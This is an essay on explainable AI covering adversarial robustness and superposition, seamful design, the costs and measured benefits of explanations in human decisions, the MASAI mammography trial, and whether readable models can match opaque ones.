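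In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between the networks' classes. The attacks found using projected gradient descent (PGD) closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave a network one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

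They also found that attacks on one model often work on another, possibly because the training data leads both models to arrange their classes in the same way. When the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with only 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes were a good guide to which other classes an attack would disturb (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Networks whose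 classes barely overlapped were still easy to fool, so overlap in that layer can't be the whole cause. The vulnerability could still come from earlier layers, which the main experiments didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it.

Shi and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bereska and others that partly conflicts with Gorton and Lewis. Adversarial training reduced the estimated number of features when the task was hard or the network was small, but increased it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. Both studies of trained networks relied on sparse autoencoders, which may not find the features a network actually uses. Shi and colleagues think it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

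### What this means for choosing a model

Of the kinds of understandability, readable gradients have the best evidence of a link to robustness, but the evidence that robustness produces readable gradients is much stronger than the evidence for the reverse. A short formula or a readable list of concepts doesn't protect a model from attack. A bank might still prefer a formula because it can calculate exactly who could cheat the model, but this only helps if the bank does the calculation and changes the model when the result is bad.

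None of these studies found that a model becomes easier to attack merely because people can understand it. The security objection to explaining models therefore depends on what an explanation reveals to someone who doesn't already have the model.

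## Does explanation disrupt the smooth use of a system?

An explanation that doesn't help attackers can still disrupt the use of a system. At a bank, for example, a loan officer has to read the explanation, computers have to calculate it, and engineers may have to build the model differently to make it possible. This complaint comes from an ideal of technology that works without anyone noticing it, which people often trace to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

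### Did Weiser want seamless computers?

Weiser (1991), in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, wrote that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear". One of his examples was the electric motor. A typical car's shop manual listed 22 of them, but drivers had no reason to think about them when starting the engine or locking the doors. He also wrote of "integrating computers seamlessly into the world", so the common belief that he wanted seamlessness has some basis.

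But Weiser meant that computers should disappear from people's attention, which isn't the same as hiding how they work. He attributed this disappearance to human psychology. Someone who reads well takes in a street sign without noticing that they are reading, although the sign is in plain view.

In his slides for the talk *Building Invisible Interfaces*, Weiser (1994) listed "seamless" as one of two misleading concepts. He argued that it is easy to make everything the same, and that the hard part is letting each thing be itself alongside other things. He wanted "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". In the same slides, he still praised invisible technology, such as a good pencil that stays out of the way of the writing.

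The two ideas are compatible if a system can show its limits without demanding attention. In his slides, Weiser discusses wireless networks whose speed changes as people move around, and asks how much of this a designer should hide. One option he lists is for applications to give feedback on the current bandwidth. He also criticises the ideal of the computer as an assistant, partly because it "misplaces trust".

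*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes Matthew Chalmers as one of the pioneers of seamful design, which he and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s. They thought that engineers had wrongly turned Weiser's idea of invisibility into a requirement for seamless integration, and that users could make good use of a system's flaws. In a game played in Sheffield in 2001, runners with satellite positioning chased online players across a map of the city. The position errors averaged about 12 metres but varied from street to street. By the second day, the runners had learned where the errors were small and waited there for players to come. But Chalmers and his colleagues accepted that consistent behaviour might matter more in law or medicine.

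Weiser's ideal therefore counts against explanations that people have to stop and study, but not against all explanations. A loan officer might come to read a short, familiar warning as easily as a street sign.

### Time, attention and delay

If the officer handles 60 applications a day and spends 30 seconds reading each explanation, the reading takes half an hour a day. It can also leave her with less attention for the rest of each application, which is harder to notice than the lost time because she may not know what she missed.

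Some explanations also take a long time to calculate. SHAP averages over every order of adding the features, but the expected prediction depends only on which features have already been added, so an exact calculation needs one value for each subset of features. With 20 features, that is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values, which take about 17 minutes for one applicant at a millisecond each. If the software also fills in the missing features with values from 100 other people's records, it needs 100 times as many predictions and takes about 29 hours. Each additional feature doubles the time.

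In practice, software usually avoids this calculation. Linear models with independent features have a simple formula, and there are fast exact methods for decision trees. For other models, the software can approximate the result by sampling the orders. With 20 features, 1,000 random orders need about 20,000 values, which takes about 20 seconds at the same speed. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders.

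Calculating an explanation delays users only if they have to wait for it. A card issuer that must approve or block a payment within a fraction of a second can do that first and calculate explanations afterwards, only for the payments it blocks. A loan officer who is supposed to use the explanation in her decision has to wait, unless the bank calculates it before she opens the file.

### Building a system around readable steps

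Post hoc explanations leave the model as it is, but other approaches require engineers to build readable steps into it. A concept bottleneck model, such as the bird identifier in the previous section, has to base its answer entirely on a list of named concepts. If two species differ only in posture and posture isn't on the list, the model can't tell them apart. An ordinary network trained to go straight from photographs to species could learn the difference without anyone naming it.

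The developers could add posture to the list, but someone would have to label it in the training photographs. They could also let the network pass along unnamed information, but then the named concepts would no longer fully account for the answer. The loss of accuracy can be small when the list is good. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and found them competitive with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The final answers also improved when a person corrected wrong concepts.

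Designers of self-driving cars face a similar choice. In a modular system, one part detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans the route. The detector might report a pedestrian standing ten metres ahead but have no way to report that she is leaning towards the road. An end-to-end system can learn to use that clue. But when a modular car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers can check whether the detector reported a pedestrian who wasn't there. Some designs keep the readable outputs and train all the parts together, but developers then need to check that the planner relies on those outputs.

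Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, see the same advantage in systems that combine a language model with web search. People can inspect what goes into and comes out of the model, such as the documents the search supplied, even though nobody can follow its calculation.

A readable step within a system constrains every decision the system makes, whereas a bank can switch off a post hoc explanation that nobody reads. Such a step makes most sense when engineers or users will regularly inspect it.

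### Do people decide better with explanations?

These drawbacks might be acceptable if explanations helped people catch a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but some also saw the model's formula and weights, while others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight.

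People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, but no better at deciding when to follow them. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the formula could have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who couldn't see it. The same happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

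The researchers suspected information overload. In another experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. When participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the clearest result concerns a single invented apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula didn't significantly change how far people's price estimates were from the model's, though it did make their estimates worse. Still, the study is good evidence that a formula simple enough to follow can distract people from the case they are judging.

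Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the models in those studies were much more accurate than their users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the model more often would have raised their scores.

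Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model reached 88%, which wasn't a significant difference. Explanations written by an expert didn't help significantly either.

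On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, when the model was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious and had made people careful.

A little arithmetic shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the model is wrong on a share r of cases, and an explanation raises people's acceptance of right advice by a and of wrong advice by w. On a task with two possible answers, their accuracy changes by

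(1 − r)a − rw

If the model is wrong 16% of the time, as it was for the beer reviews, a gain of 1 point on right advice makes up for a loss of about 5 points on wrong advice. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the same gain makes up for a loss of 49 points. A persuasive explanation of a very accurate model can therefore improve people's results even if it makes them much worse at catching errors. But simply following the model would improve those results too, so the gain doesn't show that people understood anything.

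Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect how much explanations improved their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw one kind of expert-written explanation rated the model's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But no kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing the confidence did.

### Making it easier or harder to accept an answer

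These experiments suggest that a plausible explanation can be a problem because it doesn't interrupt people, who read it and carry on. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a system might ask a loan officer for her own decision before showing her the model's.

These designs significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with just showing them explanations. But people tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the one that prevented the most mistakes. The designs were also most helpful to people who already enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do less for the users who most need help.

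A designer can also make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking the AI's answer became much easier than solving the maze unaided. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. If people do weigh effort this way, highlighting words in a beer review should do little to reduce overreliance, because they still have to read the review to know whether the highlights are misleading.

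A more recent experiment found a similar pattern with language-model assistants. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with an assistant's help. People relied more on the assistant's answers, both right and wrong, when it added supporting details. They relied less on wrong answers when the assistant provided sources, which they could check, or when its details contradicted each other, which warned them of a problem without any checking.

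Ehsan and Riedl describe how hard this checking can be without such help. ChatGPT summarised one of their papers and made up the authors, which they noticed at once. The summary also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, and one of the researchers almost missed that error. They suggest breaking a question into smaller related ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, the user has a reason to doubt its main answer.

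### Showing the seams of an AI system

All these explanations concern the model's answer, but sometimes the most useful information is about the circumstances in which people use the model. Ehsan and colleagues define a seam in an AI system as a mismatch between what its designers assumed and the actual conditions of its use.

Their main example is a loan officer, Nadia, whose software rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the features behind the decision, and nothing on the list looks wrong. But the developers last updated the model in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. New rules in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could send his application for manual review.

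Ehsan and colleagues propose a three-step process for finding seams. A team first imagines something going wrong, such as loan officers relying too much on the software. The team then asks what it could do to make that happen, a technique borrowed from failure analysis in fields such as nuclear engineering. It goes through six stages of the system's life, from collecting data to maintenance, and writes each seam as the difference between an expectation and the reality. Finally, the team chooses to show the seams that help users act on the system's advice, challenge it, or adapt the system to a purpose its designers didn't plan for. It leaves the rest hidden so that users don't get a long list of warnings.

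The researchers tried the process with 43 people, including product managers, designers, data scientists and five loan officers. Each worked through the Nadia scenario on an online whiteboard in a session of about 65 minutes, with a facilitator and some ready-made examples. They wrote 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 came from the stages after a system's release. Only one participant had been familiar with seamful design, but each produced at least one seam and applied the idea to their own project.

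That is evidence that professionals can learn the process quickly. They also said it would help users understand a system and challenge it, but the study didn't test this. Nobody made real loan decisions with and without the seams, so the study couldn't measure errors caught, time spent or whether applicants were treated more fairly. The users in the scenario were loan officers, not the applicants they refused. The researchers also favoured volunteers who had given detailed examples of their work, and these people may have been unusually keen. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative". In 2024, Georgia Tech's *New Strategic Design Approach Focuses on Turning AI Mistakes into User Benefits* reported that companies in cybersecurity, healthcare and sales were adopting the process, but gave no results.

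A bank that knew about the outdated loan limit should probably just update it. Ehsan and colleagues agree that developers should fix the seams they can and show the others, for example when regulation delays a change to the model. Participants also expected disputes within companies, because a sales team may not want customers to see a product's weaknesses.

Seams can also raise the security problem again. One loan officer in the study said they could "fiddle with the input to produce fairer decisions" if they knew that hiding applicants' race had distorted a decision. A dishonest officer could use the same knowledge to get a friend approved.

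### When an interruption is worth its cost

A bank can make a rough estimate of whether the loan officer should stop and read an explanation. Let p be the chance that the model's advice is wrong, h the amount by which the explanation raises her chance of correcting it, L the loss from an uncorrected mistake, and c the cost of her time. The interruption is worthwhile if

p × h × L > c

Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, the explanation raises her chance of correcting an error by 20 percentage points, and an uncorrected error costs £2,000. The explanation is then worth £20 per application, and ten minutes of her time at £30 an hour costs £5. The bank would also have to subtract the cost of any good decisions she wrongly overturns. If the explanation only makes her more trusting, as in some of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, h is negative and the explanation does harm even if it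 takes no time to read.

The stakes and reversibility of a decision both affect L. A bad song recommendation wastes a few seconds of the listener's time. Wrongly blocking a card payment does little harm if the customer can release it by replying to a text message, but much more if she is stranded abroad. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a house to another buyer. High stakes don't always justify an interruption, though. Nobody in a self-driving car has time to read an explanation before the car brakes, so the explanation is more useful to engineers afterwards.

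The user's power to act affects h. Nadia can order a manual review, so knowing about the outdated limit could change Ahmed's result. If the bank didn't let her override the software, the same information would only frustrate her. Ehsan and Riedl propose judging an explanation by what its user can do with it. They think many explanations have failed because they offered information that users already knew, couldn't easily check or couldn't use.

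Offering an explanation only on request lowers c, because only people who want it spend time on it. *The Simplicity Paradox* (Moreira, Kyrillos and Oliveira, 2026) recommends explanations in layers, from a simple counterfactual to technical details, and an optional "Why this song?" section for Spotify. The proposal is based on five experts' reviews of Spotify, Google Translate and ChatGPT, not on a trial with users. For a refused loan applicant, the case for an explanation on request is strong even without a trial, because she already knows the decision, so the explanation interrupts nothing, and she has good reason to read it.

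The loan officer, however, has little reason to ask for an explanation when she has just accepted wrong advice. The bank could instead interrupt her only when the application is unusual or the model's confidence is low. The apartment experiments support pointing out unusual cases, but the evidence for using confidence is weaker. When Bansal and colleagues added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure, people agreed with the model less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. People could doubt the model's answer without knowing the right one, so an officer who gets such a warning also needs the time and documents to work out the answer herself.

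## Why might testing deserve the effort more than explanation?

Much of the published case for putting testing ahead of explanation comes from medicine, because the choice there can decide which systems patients get. A hospital that insists on explanations may have to turn down software that is more accurate than anything it can explain. At a bank, the choice between explaining a model and testing it further is mostly about budgets.

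### Medicine's own record

The philosopher Alex John London set out a well-known version of the case in 2019. His argument has five steps:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and nobody is yet certain how lithium stabilises mood.
2. Causal theories in medicine have often been wrong, and patients have suffered for it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were mistaken.
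3. When causal knowledge is this patchy, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than an account of why it should.
4. Opaque models are in the same position as these treatments. They rely on associations, and someone who can read the associations still doesn't know the causes behind them.
5. If the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain, medicine should therefore prefer it, provided that tests have confirmed its accuracy.

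London doesn't extend this to every field. Structural engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to justify a design from theory, so it is reasonable to ask them to. Lending seems closer to medicine, because nobody has a complete theory of who will repay.

London also sets demanding requirements. He argues that regulators should approve a model only for the specific task on which researchers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Researchers should compare the model with current care in prospective trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. A hospital that has seen only the supplier's accuracy figure therefore can't use his argument to justify buying the software.

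His point about causes is a useful warning. One model for predicting hospital readmission linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk. A doctor who learns this knows more about the model but has no better idea of what to do for the patient. People may even be tempted to treat such a pattern as advice when they can read the model.

The history of bad theories is a weaker argument against explanation than it seems, though, because a theory of cancer is a claim about the body, while a feature attribution is a claim about the software that researchers can check against the software itself. The story of radical mastectomy is a good reason to distrust a model that merely sounds medically sensible, but a poor reason to avoid finding out what the model does.

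### Other arguments for putting tests first

*Believing in Black Boxes* (McCoy, Brenna and colleagues, 2022) relies on evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials above reasoning from biological mechanisms. It compares explaining a model to describing a drug's mechanism, and concludes that a model can have good evidence behind it without an explanation. This argument would hold even if medical theories were usually right, because a correct account of how a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't show that patients who take it live longer.

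However, that ranking concerns whether a treatment works for a group of people. If a trial left out pregnant women, a doctor with a pregnant patient has to reason partly from what she knows about mechanisms. Someone using a model on an unusual patient has the same problem and may want to know what the model relies on.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, doubt that explanations can help with that patient. Suppose a saliency map highlights part of a lung on an X-ray. The doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow there, its density or something irrelevant. She has to guess, and she may assume that the model relied on what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to earn trust. They still consider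 explanations useful for developers examining how a model behaves in general.

*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post hoc explanations make people feel they understand a model when they don't, because the reasons given may not be why the model produced its output. It concludes that regulators should focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness rather than require such explanations. This objection doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models.

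Computer scientists had the same argument in 2017, when NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it is, while Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that it isn't. LeCun argued that thorough testing matters more, and that people who have to choose will take an accurate system they can't interpret over a less accurate one they can. That choice is easy if the accuracy figures will hold up in use. Caruana had reason to doubt that they always would, because a medical model in his own research had scored well despite a dangerous fault.

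### How well have researchers tested explanations?

If medical software needs evidence that it works, explanations do too. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", which left 253 papers. Three people scored each paper: 16 were off topic, 109 had no human study and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original total.

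The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, and their list of phrases left out "user study", a standard name for this kind of experiment. Their total also includes papers that may never have proposed an explanation for people to use. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure to just 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that only one in five had tested explanations with users.

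Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Others used students in place of the doctors or pilots the system was meant for, or only asked participants whether they found it explainable.

Researchers often score explanations with formulas instead, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested five of these formulas by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether the scores fell. Two scored the intact explanation higher at least 95% of the time. Another two, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, scored the damaged version higher in about two-thirds of comparisons. The fifth usually scored the intact explanation above one with random noise, but tended to score it below one with shuffled values. A developer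 who picked the wrong formula could therefore make an explanation worse while improving its score.

### What a large trial can establish

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is a good example of testing an AI system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

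The researchers published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women and a later analysis of cancer detection in all participants. The software cut the number of readings by about 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

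| Outcome | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening is less impressive if the programme also misses more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than in the control group. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial is good evidence that halving much of the reading didn't cause many more missed cancers. It doesn't show that the software reduced them, although some news reports gave that impression.

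The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit. With the software, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, out of 7.95 found either at screening or later, which gives the 80.5% sensitivity. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the woman. Finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

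Even so, if the Swedish trial's results carried over, a ban on opaque software could mean that a programme screening 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers annually. At least some of those women would very likely benefit from earlier treatment.

Whether the results carry over is uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the researchers pointed out that they had used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, AI systems reading mammograms on their own had an average AUC of about 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. But the review's predicted range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96, so a programme can't assume that it will get the average.

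### What did the software show the radiologists?

MASAI isn't a pure test of unexplained AI. The radiologists saw risk scores, which are just outputs, but the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. These marks are partial explanations, much like saliency maps, because they indicate which part of the image lies behind a high score, though not what is wrong there.

Nobody can tell from the trial how much the marks helped, because the two groups differed in the number of readers as well as in what those readers saw. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed a third group whose radiologists got the same triage but no marks.

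Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, while the software acted as an independent third reader. If its score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Reading by all three did better than the conventional method, even though the initial readers could learn nothing from the software. The doctors at the conference still had to decide what to do about each case.

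Software can also choose who gets a further test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI had rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This is useful evidence about MRI for the women the software picked, but it doesn't establish that the software picks better than a simpler rule, such as scanning women with dense breasts.

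### Is a model like a drug?

London's comparison with aspirin and lithium is weak because a supplier can replace a model with an update, whereas a tablet bought today contains the same compound that doctors tested decades ago. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the two were about equal, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

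The update looks like an improvement, but a programme that installed it and kept MASAI's rules would send different women to a second reader. The trial can't show exactly what would happen to them. Researchers also needed about two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, so a supplier can easily release a new version before the results for the old one are available.

The inputs can change too. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* explains that the developers calibrated Transpara so that about a tenth of examinations in a screening population would get each score. With other machines or patients, the share getting the top score might be larger or smaller, and so might the radiologists' workload. Sánchez gives a more serious example from another field, a model for detecting sepsis that hospitals were already using. When independent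 researchers checked it, its AUC was only 0.63.

Drugs aren't completely stable either. An antibiotic can keep the same formula and stop working because the bacteria have changed. Doctors respond by monitoring resistance, much like the continuing audit that London asks for. The differences between models and drugs therefore make testing more expensive, because a hospital has to repeat it. These differences are a reason to explain models only if explanations help people predict which changes will matter. For instance, an engineer who knew that a model relied on fine image texture would know to retest it before the hospital bought a scanner that smooths images.

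The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly follows the testing approach. It asks for evidence that diagnostic software is safe and effective for its stated use, and has no general rule requiring explainable models. In one trial that Sánchez describes, a system that detects eye damage in people with diabetes met the FDA's targets without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Many other devices reach the market without a new clinical trial, because the maker only has to show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan that sets out the updates they expect to make and how they will test them.

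Explanation does affect whether some medical software is regulated. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption.

### Why people may still need reasons

An accurate AI system helps patients only if somebody acts correctly on its output. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so judging it by its own score would have badly overestimated how much it helped the doctors.

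GPT-4 can give reasons at length, but access to it didn't raise the doctors' scores. That result is a better argument for testing doctors and software together, as MASAI did, than for explanation. Defenders of explanation can fairly say that doctors need to understand an answer to know when to accept it. But if an explanation helps doctors and software work together, a trial that includes it should be able to show the benefit.

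Will Fleisher offers a different defence of post hoc explanations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He accepts that they are approximate but argues that they can still be useful, like the simplified models that scientists use. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it still helps physicists understand how pressure depends on temperature. By the same reasoning, an explanation can leave out part of a model's calculation if the omission doesn't matter for the user's purpose.

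Selbæk and Hammer roughly measured how much explanations leave out. They turned explanations into curves that show the effect of each feature, read off the values for new cases and added them up. On 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' predictions, and the LIME curves for 54%. The LIME figure understates what its explanations convey, because the curves tend to be too flat, and rescaling them raised it to 76%. Accounting for 80% of the variation could be very useful to a developer who wants to know which features generally matter, but it is less satisfactory for a doctor, whose patient may be one of the cases that the curves describe badly.

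The moral objection doesn't depend on whether explanations improve results. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people subject to an institution's rules need to understand those rules to look after their own interests and hold the institution to account. Suppose a bank's model is right about 99% of applicants. A woman it wrongly refuses can't use that figure to show she is in the other 1%. She needs to know what counted against her, and it would be odd to say she has no claim to this because the model is rarely wrong.

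This claim seems stronger for loans than for scans. A bank chooses its own lending rules, and an applicant can object that a rule is unfair. Nobody decided that a shadow on a mammogram should be a sign of cancer. A woman whom the clinic recalls mainly needs to know whether she has cancer, and further tests can answer that. She may still want to be told that software helped read her mammogram and how often that software is wrong. London's argument can't show that good results cancel the bank's duty to the applicant, but the bank doesn't meet that duty by sending a plausible explanation that is false.

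### Could a readable model be just as accurate?

Rudin thinks much of this dispute rests on a false choice, because she denies that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. When the data are in tables with meaningful features, such as age or income, she finds that simple and complex models often do about equally well. She expects this because, if a great many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Analysts who can read a model may also spot and correct errors in the data, which improves the next version.

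Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found strong support for her view in one setting. They compared ten kinds of model at identifying people who had ever had a heart attack, using a health survey of 442,067 Americans. The readable one, an explainable boosting machine, learns a curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, and adds up their contributions. After the researchers removed two features that revealed the answer, its AUC was 0.843 and the best opaque model's was 0.844. The researchers had decided beforehand to ignore differences smaller than 0.005. The readable model also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the most accurate model took 19 minutes.

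This case favoured simple models. Even an ordinary logistic regression reached 0.8405, so the survey data apparently contained few patterns that only a complex model could detect. The study covered only past heart attacks, so it doesn't show that any of the models can predict future ones.

Readability had only a modest effect on fairness. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the model caught 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women. They could see in the model how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking, and they nearly closed the gap by editing it. But using separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and that method also worked on an opaque model.

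Selbæk and Hammer's conclusion gives Rudin less support. On their classification datasets, four kinds of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations reached 0.895. They suggest keeping the opaque model and explaining it, since this preserves the extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the readable model would.

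Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage to interactions between features, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients. Curves for single features can't show interactions, so a doctor would get the more accurate prediction with an explanation that omits the reason for the extra accuracy. Readable models may also lose less accuracy than the comparison suggests, because the one Selbæk and Hammer tested couldn't use interactions at all, whereas an explainable boosting machine can use some.

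Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, since a single pixel means nothing to a reader. She and her colleagues have built readable networks for them. One of these, which Donnelly and colleagues described in *AsymMirai* (2024), estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from differences between her left and right breasts. A radiologist can look at the places where the two differ most. The network was almost as accurate as Mirai, the opaque model it was based on. A screening programme choosing between them would still face the trade-off between accuracy and readability that Rudin often avoids with data in tables.

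## What do performance tests miss, and can explanation find it?

A fault discovered in a mid-1990s project made Caruana wary of test scores. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that one of the methods produced readable if-then rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

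The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent these people home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have survived because of extra care.

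### Why the test favoured the error

The original study, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), built eight models using data from 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. Its main measure was the error rate among patients a model predicted would survive. A model could put asthmatics in that group without doing badly on this measure, because most asthmatics in the test data had survived in intensive care.

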